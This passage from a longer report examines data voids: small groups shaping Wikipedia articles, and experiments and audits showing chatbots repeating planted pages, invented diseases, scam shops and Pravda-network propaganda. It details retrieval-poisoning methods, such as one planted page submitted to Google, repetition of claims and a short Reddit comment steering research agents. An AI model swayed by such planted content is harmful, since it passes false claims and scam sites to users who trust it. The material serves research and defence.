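Larger editions have had similar trouble. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven people from mainland China after investigating a group of Chinese editors. Twelve others lost their administrative rights, including four of the ten most active administrators of the Chinese Wikipedia. In December 2022 the Foundation banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of the Arabic edition, for conflict-of-interest editing. A human rights organisation alleged that the Saudi government controlled them.

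### A persistent minority on a specialised subject

The English Wikipedia has far too many administrators for a small group to take over the whole site, but the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue in *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* that a handful of editors shaped its account of the Holocaust in Poland for about a decade. They read 25 articles and nearly 300 of the pages where editors discuss them, and interviewed editors who work on the subject.

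For decades after the Second World War, the dominant account in Poland was that most Poles had been disgusted by German antisemitism and many had risked their lives for Jewish neighbours. Later research found that some Poles did help Jews at great risk, but that antisemitism and anti-Jewish violence were common. In 2000 the historian Jan Gross described how Poles in Jedwabne killed their Jewish neighbours in 1941. Most historians accepted his main findings, while nationalists saw them as an attack on Poland. Grabowski and Klein conclude that Wikipedia's articles on this history leaned towards the nationalist side, exaggerating Polish help, playing down Polish antisemitism, and blaming Jews for their own persecution.

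Historians had written a great deal about the subject, so this was not a data void in the usual sense, but Wikipedia lacked enough editors with the knowledge and patience to use that work. Much of the evidence is in Polish, and someone who comes in to settle a dispute can't easily tell a respected historian from a fringe one. Editors settle disputes by discussion, which favours people willing to continue for months. Grabowski told Haaretz, in remarks that The Forward reprinted, that he was shocked by how few people were involved.

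The sourcing rule may not help much when the sources are part of the dispute. Grabowski and Klein accuse Poland's state Institute of National Remembrance of working to clear the country's reputation. The institute had 2,519 full-time employees in 2020, 411 of them with doctorates, and its publications can look as scholarly as those of its critics.

The article "Rescue of Jews by Poles during the Holocaust" had up to 1,700 views a month, compared with nearly 270,000 for "Holocaust". Grabowski and Klein point out that even that smaller readership is larger than any monograph or journal article on the subject reaches.

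Several of the editors Grabowski and Klein criticised replied. prchiz.pl's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) lists responses by Piotr Konieczny in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza, by Volunteer Marek on Substack, and by Richard Tylman. They reject the charge of distortion and dispute the two historians' reading of their edits. Grabowski is also prominent in the wider argument over Polish history. The historians' examples come from a close reading of selected articles, so they can show that particular passages are wrong but not how much of the whole subject is affected.

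In 2019, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, had already required high-quality, mainly academic sources for articles on Polish history during the war. It opened a new case after the essay appeared, and in May 2023 it barred three editors, including one who had opposed the group, from the subject. The committee rules on how editors behave and leaves the content to them, so its decision did not settle whose version of events was right. Correcting the articles still required people who knew the history and were willing to join the argument.

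### Do obscure articles change what people write?

A slanted article does little harm if nobody uses it. Two randomised experiments tested whether new Wikipedia articles influence professionals, who might be expected to rely on better sources.

Thompson and Hanley asked doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They published a randomly chosen half in January 2015 and withheld the rest. In the following months, the wording of journal papers shifted more toward that of the published articles than that of the unpublished ones, mainly among papers on closely related topics. The researchers' rough estimate is that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

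Academic papers that the students cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations than those cited in the unpublished ones, according to one statistical model, but another model found no significant difference. A second round, with 45 articles on econometrics, drew about a thirtieth as many readers per article and was too small to detect an effect. An article on a subject this unpopular may have almost no influence, even if its author controls it completely.

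The second experiment took place in Ireland, where lower courts must follow decisions of the Supreme Court. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) worked with law students and lecturers to write summaries of 154 Supreme Court cases, grouped into pairs of similar cases. They put one summary from each pair on Wikipedia in 2019 and 2020. Before that, Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish legal cases, so the researchers' topic share was close to 90%.

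Judges of the High Court, which hears serious cases first, cited the summarised decisions more often. The increase was 0.129 citations per case a month, about 66% of the earlier average of 0.193. There was no significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. Thompson and colleagues think workload may explain this, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the higher courts one for every 26. The wording of judgments also became more similar to the summaries, although the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers could not tell how much of the influence came through judges and how much through lawyers.

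During the experiment, other editors corrected small points of wording and formatting in the 77 published articles, but nobody made a substantive change. The articles were careful summaries and may not have needed more, but a subtle mistake would also have gone uncorrected if no reader knew the case well enough to notice it. Neither experiment tested false information, so although they show that an unopposed article can influence experts, they don't show whether experts would have believed a false one.

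### What made control last, and what ended it

Exposure had very different effects depending on whether anyone was there to defend the articles.

| Case | Began | Public exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhemao | 2012 | June 2022 | Editors deleted most of the articles the same month |
| Scots Wikipedia | About 2013 | August 2020 | Editors began a large clean-up |
| Croatian Wikipedia | 2011 or earlier | 2013 | Editors of other editions banned the leading administrator in 2020 |
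| Holocaust in Poland | About a decade before the 2023 essay | By 2020 | Arbitrators barred three editors from the subject in 2023 |

The lone writers lasted because few other editors could judge the language they wrote in or the sources they relied on, and because they had earned enough trust that nobody felt a need to check their work. Once somebody did, they were soon stopped. Zhemao, for example, had no real allies, and Wikipedia's record of every edit let volunteers trace what she had written.

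The groups lasted even though people had noticed them. Croatian newspapers had described the problem seven years before the ban, and Grabowski had written about the Polish articles in Gazeta Wyborcza in 2020. Besides evidence, critics needed somebody with authority over the administrators or the patience to outlast the other side, and neither was easy to find among the people already editing those pages.

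In all four cases, outsiders provided at least some of the help: a novelist, a Reddit user, editors of other language editions, and two historians. They could compare the articles with something else, such as the Russian Wikipedia, their own knowledge of Scots or the academic literature. This would be harder for a subject that nobody had covered elsewhere.

Removing a dominant writer also doesn't attract new ones. The Scots Wikipedia now has 34,043 articles and three administrators, so another determined newcomer could still write a large part of it.

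## What does a chatbot say when its web search finds only a few pages?

A chatbot gives its user a finished answer without showing most of the choices that led to it, whereas a reader who doubts a Wikipedia article can check its references and editing history.

### From a question to an answer

After a model searches the web, the system adds text from the retrieved pages to the user's prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on that text, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025).

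A chatbot's answer leaves out most of the pages its search returns. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website was sending a log of its searches to the user's browser, and in September and October 2025 they collected these logs for a set of hard research questions. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, read only a small part of the results, and cited even less. It cited 229 (about 2%) of the 9,587 retrieved pages in their analysis. This selection offers little protection in a data void, where the model has only a few relevant pages to choose from.

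A chatbot's answer can also leave out the warning signs on a search results page. A parent who typed "Ulvexa" into a search engine might see three relevant results, all from unfamiliar sites, followed by pages about products with similar names. None of the results would come from a hospital, newspaper or regulator, and Google might add its banner about poor matches. The chatbot's answer may have the same length and layout whether the model read two pages or twenty, and three links to pages by one seller look much like links to three independent sources.

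The authoritative tone of AI search tools also makes it hard for users to tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism warned in the Columbia Journalism Review. They gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, Fortune (2025) reported, and were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer.

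Chatbots can also report that they found nothing. Before Guerra and colleagues published their planted pages, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56 made-up topics. It denied that 17 of them existed and linked the other six to something real. Three of those six answers included unsupported claims.

### What one planted page can do

Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 false but harmless claims and kept 56 after checking that a chatbot's web search found little or nothing about them. The claims covered business, health, law, politics and technology, and represented all five of Golebiewski and boyd's kinds of data void. One claim was that small aircraft are always red, which the researchers tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. They published one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, with invented details, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato", that would be easy to recognise in an answer.

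The researchers placed 20 pages on an established website more than six years old (high visibility), 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google (medium visibility), and 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to find (low visibility). Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses. Every prompt mentioned the planted phrase or claim, because the researchers assumed that somebody had already persuaded the user to look it up.

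The researchers call a page "cited" if the response contains material from it and links to it, "used" if the response contains its material without a link, and "listed" if the response links to it but takes nothing from it. Of the 504 responses, 144 cited the planted page, 5 used it and 7 listed it, a total of 31%. All but the 5 that used it without a link gave the reader a way to open the page.

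The table shows how often the page appeared in any of these ways.

| Visibility | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Visibility had the strongest effect. No low-visibility page appeared in an answer, presumably because the search tools had not found those pages. Excluding them raises the overall rate to 42.3%. A data void therefore doesn't help someone whose page is missing from the index, but submitting a new site to Google was enough to get a page into more than a quarter of the answers.

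How often the page appeared also varied across the five kinds of void, from about 19% of responses about problematic queries to about 49% of those about breaking news. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for visibility and other factors. They suggest that recent pages about a real event may have an advantage and that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation.

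Some voids were much easier to exploit than others, and the experiment could not show why. One page planted on the established website appeared in all nine responses about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi, while another on the same site appeared in none of the nine about phones returning to infrared file transfer.

The user's tone and choice of model made little difference to how often the page appeared. It appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 34% of responses to excited ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The three models' overall rates were between 30% and 33%, although Gemini's rate depended far more than ChatGPT's on whether the page was on the established website. The results rule out effects large enough to double or halve the odds, but not smaller ones.

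Users may be more likely to see the planted page when their questions repeat more of its story. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of responses instead of 31%. The added phrases resemble the search terms that promoters of a conspiracy theory give people.

A planted page does less harm if the answer includes a warning that nothing else supports it. Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used the page (26.8%) included such a warning or any other sign of doubt. Sceptical questions produced a warning more often (18 of 44 answers) than neutral questions did (8 of 50). Over the whole experiment, 109 responses, or about 22%, repeated material from the page with no sign of doubt. That is probably a better estimate of how often a user would be misled than the 31%, which includes answers with doubts about the page and answers that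 merely listed it.

Guerra and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because they published only one page per topic. Several pages on different sites might be easier to find and would seem to confirm one another. The researchers also did not test the same kind of false claim on well-covered subjects, so the experiment can't show how much of the 31% is due to the void. The closest comparison is one topic that attached a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails to the heavily reported Jeffrey Epstein case. The planted page appeared in one of the nine responses on that topic, but nine responses are too few to conclude much from.

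### Tests with invented companies

Marketing firms have run similar tests, with less consistent results. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test in which Ahrefs asked chatbots 56 questions about Xarumei, a brand it had made up. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, sometimes confusing the name with the phone maker Xiaomi. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 correctly, while Gemini and Google's AI Mode often did not treat the brand as real because they found nothing about it.

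These differences between chatbots look much larger than those in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, but the two tests measured different things. Ahrefs gave ChatGPT credit for answering accurately from the brand's own website, while Guerra and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as a success for the attacker. Keeping to the available source prevents a chatbot from inventing details, but it doesn't help if the source is false.

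The marketing agency Fractl also invented a company, and ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026 that chatbots recommended it in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a chatbot normally recommends.

### What makes a page persuasive to a model?

Generative engine optimization (GEO), named by analogy with SEO, is the practice of writing pages so that web-searching models are more likely to use or cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that businesses including cannabis gummy sellers, hair-transplant clinics and gold investment firms have influenced chatbot answers with their own promotional posts.

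Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding references to a page that ranked fifth increased its presence in answers by up to 115%. They then analysed their ChatGPT logs to see how 15 page features correlated with retrieval and citation. Pages that contained accurate technical terms, statistics and references were more likely to be retrieved and cited. Fluently written pages were less likely to be retrieved or cited, and keyword-stuffed pages were less likely to be retrieved. These are correlations, and pages with statistics may have been more useful for the difficult factual questions in the set.

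In the data-void experiment, 46 of the 56 planted pages had five of the features that looked most promising, and the other ten had none. The features made no significant difference. One likely explanation is that GEO helps a page beat its competitors, and these pages had hardly any. But only ten pages lacked the features, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how a model answers when retrieved pages disagree. They collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those passages, and recorded which side it took. They repeated this with many pairs to calculate how often the model sided with each passage.

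The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, mostly favoured the passage that was more relevant to the question. Adding a sentence that said the text was about the question made them substantially more likely to favour a passage, even though it added no evidence. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or made them slightly less likely to favour it. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that pages with references get cited more often, because a model can cite a page without accepting its answer. Wan and colleagues also removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models often could not tell whether a passage came from a health agency or a blog.

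*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested whether naming a statement's source affects a model's answers. The experiment gave 13 openly available models conflicting statements attributed to different kinds of invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals or social media, but repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse the preference.

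A preference for official sources has no effect when no official source has covered the subject. And if repetition can outweigh a government source, several pages making the same claim may influence a chatbot more than the single pages that Guerra and colleagues planted, even if one person wrote them all.

Text added to an existing page can be enough to sway a model. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes an experiment in which one short comment could change the recommendations of three open-source research agents, programs that run many searches and compile a report. The researchers simulated the altered pages to avoid polluting the real web. They did not attack commercial products, but they measured how often these cite material written by users, which made up about 12% of the citations from Gemini's Deep Research tool and a much smaller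 share of those from OpenAI's.

### The hot-dog champion and Google's response

The best-known demonstration on the live web took place in February 2026, when Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website claiming to be a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim by the next day. Gizmodo reports that the tools credited him with winning the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship.

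Germain's test is an anecdote, so it can't show how often such a trick works, but it shows that one ordinary blog post can be enough for it to work. Few people would search for hot-dog champions among technology journalists, and nobody else had reason to write about them. A false claim about his employer or his published articles would have had to compete with far more pages.

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company's AI answers were "99% spam-free", BGR reports. Even if that is right, we can infer little about rare searches from an average over all searches. BGR also cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before.

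On 15 May 2026 Google added a sentence to its spam policies to make clear that they also cover AI-generated responses in its search engine (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, 2026). PPC Land points out that the change explicitly applied existing rules to AI answers and created no new ones. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, and it can lower a site's ranking or remove the site altogether.

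Germain returned to the subject that month in *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). Google told him that the edit was a clarification and that its approach had not changed. The same week, an SEO specialist used Germain's method to make Google tell people that he was good at building sandcastles. Other specialists had noticed changes in recent months that suggested Google and other companies were testing solutions.

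Enforcement depends on finding the offending text, and Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why this is difficult at the source. For example, if a misleading claim is in a comment on a large forum, Google can hardly remove the whole forum. A single article about hot dogs also doesn't look much like the mass-produced pages that spam filters usually target.

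Google has nevertheless become more active against spam, and by early October it had released four spam updates in 2026. Google explains that there is far more new content than before, and that it now uses AI to catch more of the spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*).

Some evidence suggests that self-promotion has become less effective on competitive subjects. Lily Ray, a search consultant, examined Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software, looking for companies that had published "best of" lists ranking themselves first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the answers that cited such a list did not recommend the company that wrote it. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies that Google has penalised. The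 result may not carry over to data voids, since Google has plenty of rival business software to recommend but might find no alternatives in a data void.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly related to screen use. According to Smithsonian Magazine, in early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed.

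The papers were full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the entire paper was made up. Osmanovic Thunström expected the blog posts to be too few to have any effect and the preprints to be filtered out, but she says in an interview that chatbots picked up both (Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*).

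Unlike the users in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, she did not have to mention the invented name. She first described red or pink eyelids, and the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and exposure to blue light, it eventually suggested bixonimania. Real conditions came first because doctors have written a great deal about them. The invented one had an advantage only once she had given a combination of details that hardly any other page described.

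It isn't clear from Osmanovic Thunström's interview whether the chatbots' information about the disease came from training data or from web retrieval, and both may have played a part. She designed the project around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also says that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. She noticed the effect immediately, which suggests retrieval.

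People made the same mistake in a peer-reviewed journal article, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because it seemed independent of her. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints.

### Scam shops

Shoppers can lose money through the same weakness. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products or whether they had a website for a particular region. Antipov (2026) reports 6,795 answers in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Podqi looked for sites that impersonated real retailers, posed as ones that had closed, or sold counterfeit goods.

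Such sites turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Among the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT warned shoppers most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site.

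Smaller brands appeared most likely to lose their place to scam sites. The brands in the test ranged from little-known names to Lululemon and Birkenstock. A small brand may have one modest site with few links to it, so a convincing copy can match it more easily.

Questions about regional websites were also more likely than others to produce risky answers. Some brands probably have no separate site for the shopper's country, so the pages that best match the question may be fakes. A model that prioritizes relevance, like the older models in Wan and colleagues' experiments, would be more likely to rely on such pages.

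A void can also form around a name that used to be well covered. When the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent business, scammers built copies of its website, and ChatGPT's shopping results directed people to fake stores. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that researchers suspect deliberate "AI poisoning". The scammers may not have needed to do that, since shoppers were still searching for the name and the retailer was no longer competing for those searches.

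## When obscure sites appear in chatbot answers, is it manipulation or scarcity?

Researchers who study Russian propaganda disagree about why chatbots cite a network of pro-Kremlin websites that hardly anyone visits. Some think the network floods the web with false claims so that chatbots will repeat them. Others think chatbots cite these sites only when they can find little else on a subject.

### The case for LLM grooming

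The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", began in April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. They only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

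The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. In February 2025 the nonprofit suggested that the articles were really aimed at AI. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with claims so that language models will absorb or retrieve them.

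The best-known evidence came the next month from NewsGuard, a company that produces and sells reliability ratings for news sites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims. Its analysts gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. When the analysts asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

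NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Kremlin propagandists had thought of the tactic, but not that the owners of the Pravda network built it to influence AI.

The audit doesn't show how the claims reached the chatbots. NewsGuard says grooming works through both search results and training data, but only 56 of the 450 responses linked to Pravda articles, and some of those responses debunked the claim. So at least 95 of the 151 responses that repeated a claim had no such link, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. Those chatbots may have got the claim from another site, from training data or from the question itself.

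### An audit that blames data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (October 2025). They argue instead that chatbots cite Pravda sites when credible outlets have written little about a subject, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the chatbots.

On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Because chatbots can answer the same question differently, they asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 responses. In each prompt, they requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links.

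Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five closely followed details in particular Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The broad questions produced no Pravda citations at all.

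| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Only four of the 34 responses that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, while a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Just one explicitly called the Pravda site itself a source of disinformation.

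The 8% average combines very different rates for each chatbot. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda. All of Copilot's citations were in answers to the narrower questions, so it cited Pravda in 28 of those 80 answers, or 35%.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, and none of those 14 cited Pravda. A data void that only Pravda had filled could plausibly explain Copilot's links, but it less easily explains most of the false answers. Gemini might have relied on other websites or its training data, or guessed.

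Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely, because the responses contained no invented web addresses and several chatbots gave the same wrong answers. But they acknowledge that they didn't test other explanations and can't rule out guessing.

### Why the audits got such different results

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard treated chatbots as having repeated claims even when the chatbots had flagged those claims as disinformation.

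The last objection is only partly fair. Under its published scoring rules, NewsGuard counts a response as a debunk if the response classifies the claim as misinformation. But it also counts a response that repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution" as misinformation, so the 33% includes some answers that expressed doubt.

The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites the chatbot to supply a reason. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes-or-no answer. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were requests for deliberate misinformation, and Alyukov and colleagues used none of these.

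NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and others want help producing propaganda. This is a general defence, not a reply to Alyukov and colleagues. It is a good reason to test these prompts, but combining their results with those from innocent questions in one percentage makes it hard to tell how often an ordinary user would be misled.

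NewsGuard found that chatbots cited Pravda in 12% of responses, and Alyukov and colleagues found 8%. The audits' results differ more on how often chatbots endorsed the claims, which depends more on how the researchers phrased questions and scored answers.

The smaller audit has its own weaknesses. It ran on one day, several weeks after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to the network, so companies may already have made changes. The comparison between broad and narrow claims rests on only 13 questions, though the researchers repeated them. They also inferred the voids from the type of claim instead of measuring what a search returned. Because the narrow questions copied details from Pravda stories, the close match in wording may explain some citations. A fairer comparison would use equally specific questions about well-covered claims.

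A larger problem is that the audit couldn't distinguish the effects of training from those of retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have made Pravda links appear across all kinds of questions, but links are evidence only of retrieval. To test for grooming through training, they would have needed to ask the same questions with web search turned off or examine the training data.

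### What later audits found

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, published another audit of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) covered 300 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% cited Russian state media or other sites tied to the Russian state, but the responses included only two links to the Pravda network.

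This may be because ISD asked about broad subjects that many outlets have covered, such as peace talks and refugees. Companies may also have started blocking Pravda sites. The wording of the question mattered here too. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to biased questions and 24% of responses to questions that asked for material to support a pro-Russian view. The audit counted sources rather than false claims, so the 18% isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33%. Maristany de las Casas concludes that researchers have too little access to data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening.

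NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), published that December, reported that ten chatbots repeated Russian false claims in 20% of responses to 30 prompts, a lower rate than in the company's March audit. Some still cited Pravda, including for a claim that the German chancellor had staged drone incidents at airports. The two tests used different prompts, so the lower rate doesn't prove that chatbots improved. NewsGuard was also using the result to promote its own data as a safeguard.

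A small test in November also suggests that individual data voids can close. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's original questions, and both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. Journalists and researchers had been writing about those claims for months, which could explain the result, though the writer describes the test as anecdotal.

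Language may also matter. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, refers to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable pages. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but all five have large news industries, so this doesn't contradict the tests in smaller languages.

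### Can both explanations be right?

NewsGuard's staff have also blamed data voids. In June 2025, four months before Alyukov and colleagues published their paper, Sadeghi wrote that chatbots do well on heavily reported events and badly where credible coverage is thin. For example, nearly all the chatbots NewsGuard tested correctly described the massacre of Ukrainian civilians at Bucha. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, argued in a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news sources a model can reach. Ridl, a journal about Russian affairs, also sees no contradiction between the two audits.

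Part of the dispute is about what "grooming" means. Alyukov and colleagues mainly use the word for getting claims into training data, while NewsGuard also uses it for getting them into search results. If Copilot finds a Pravda page because no reliable outlet has covered a rumour, NewsGuard can call this successful grooming, Alyukov and colleagues can call it a data void, and both could be right.

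The evidence suggests that, for retrieval, a lack of other sources matters more than the number of pages promoting a claim. The Pravda network has promoted the claim that the United States runs secret bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, but when Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots about it in general terms, none cited the network. Guerra and colleagues got an invented claim into many answers with only one page. Neither result shows how much publishing more pages would add. A researcher could test that by planting one page about each of several invented subjects and a hundred about each of several others, then comparing the answers.

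NewsGuard says the Pravda network published about 18,000 articles for each of its false claims, a figure that appears to come from dividing 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims NewsGuard has identified. At that rate, if reliable outlets had published 20 pages about one of the claims, the network's topic share would be 99.9%. But many of the articles presumably repeat none of the claims, since the network republishes Russian state media wholesale. Many others must be copies or translations, of which a search engine might show only one or two.

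Volume could still help a network fill data voids without concentrating on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network is targeting data voids, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western outlets have covered the subject. They argue that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But nobody knows in advance which rumour people will ask about. A network that republishes everything automatically will already have a page when somebody asks about a rumour that other outlets ignored.

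Propagandists can also create the gap themselves. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen who was training Ukrainian forces. Before that, the only person with that name online was an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that several of its employees had that name, but none was an F-16 instructor. By then, chatbots from You.com and Meta were repeating the story.

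The same invention created both the false story and the void. Golebiewski and boyd would probably classify the pilot's name as a strategic new term, like "crisis actor", except that its inventors needed only days to fill the results.

Other groups have also published large amounts of text aimed at chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank. The site published a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. The Guardian called this an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, wrote that an advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is better evidence of intent than anything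 published about the Pravda network, but it doesn't show whether the reports changed any answers.

A site can also influence chatbots through other pages that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that editors had cited Pravda pages in Wikipedia articles, and that users had cited them in Community Notes, the corrections people attach to posts on X. A chatbot that avoids Pravda's own sites could still pick up a claim from one of those articles or notes.

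Blocking the network may therefore have little effect on the claims it spreads. In May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating the same Russian claims from other unreliable sites. Sadeghi attributes this to the number of places where the claims had appeared. A shortage of good pages would produce the same result, because the chatbots would use the next available source.

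### A one-man guide to the US midterms

Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post reported that a little-known website called the Ballot Brief had become a common source for chatbots' answers about the elections, even though they were widely covered elsewhere.

One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the Ballot Brief and uses AI to produce its pages. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes it as a site built to influence chatbots' answers and quotes the Post's test results. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

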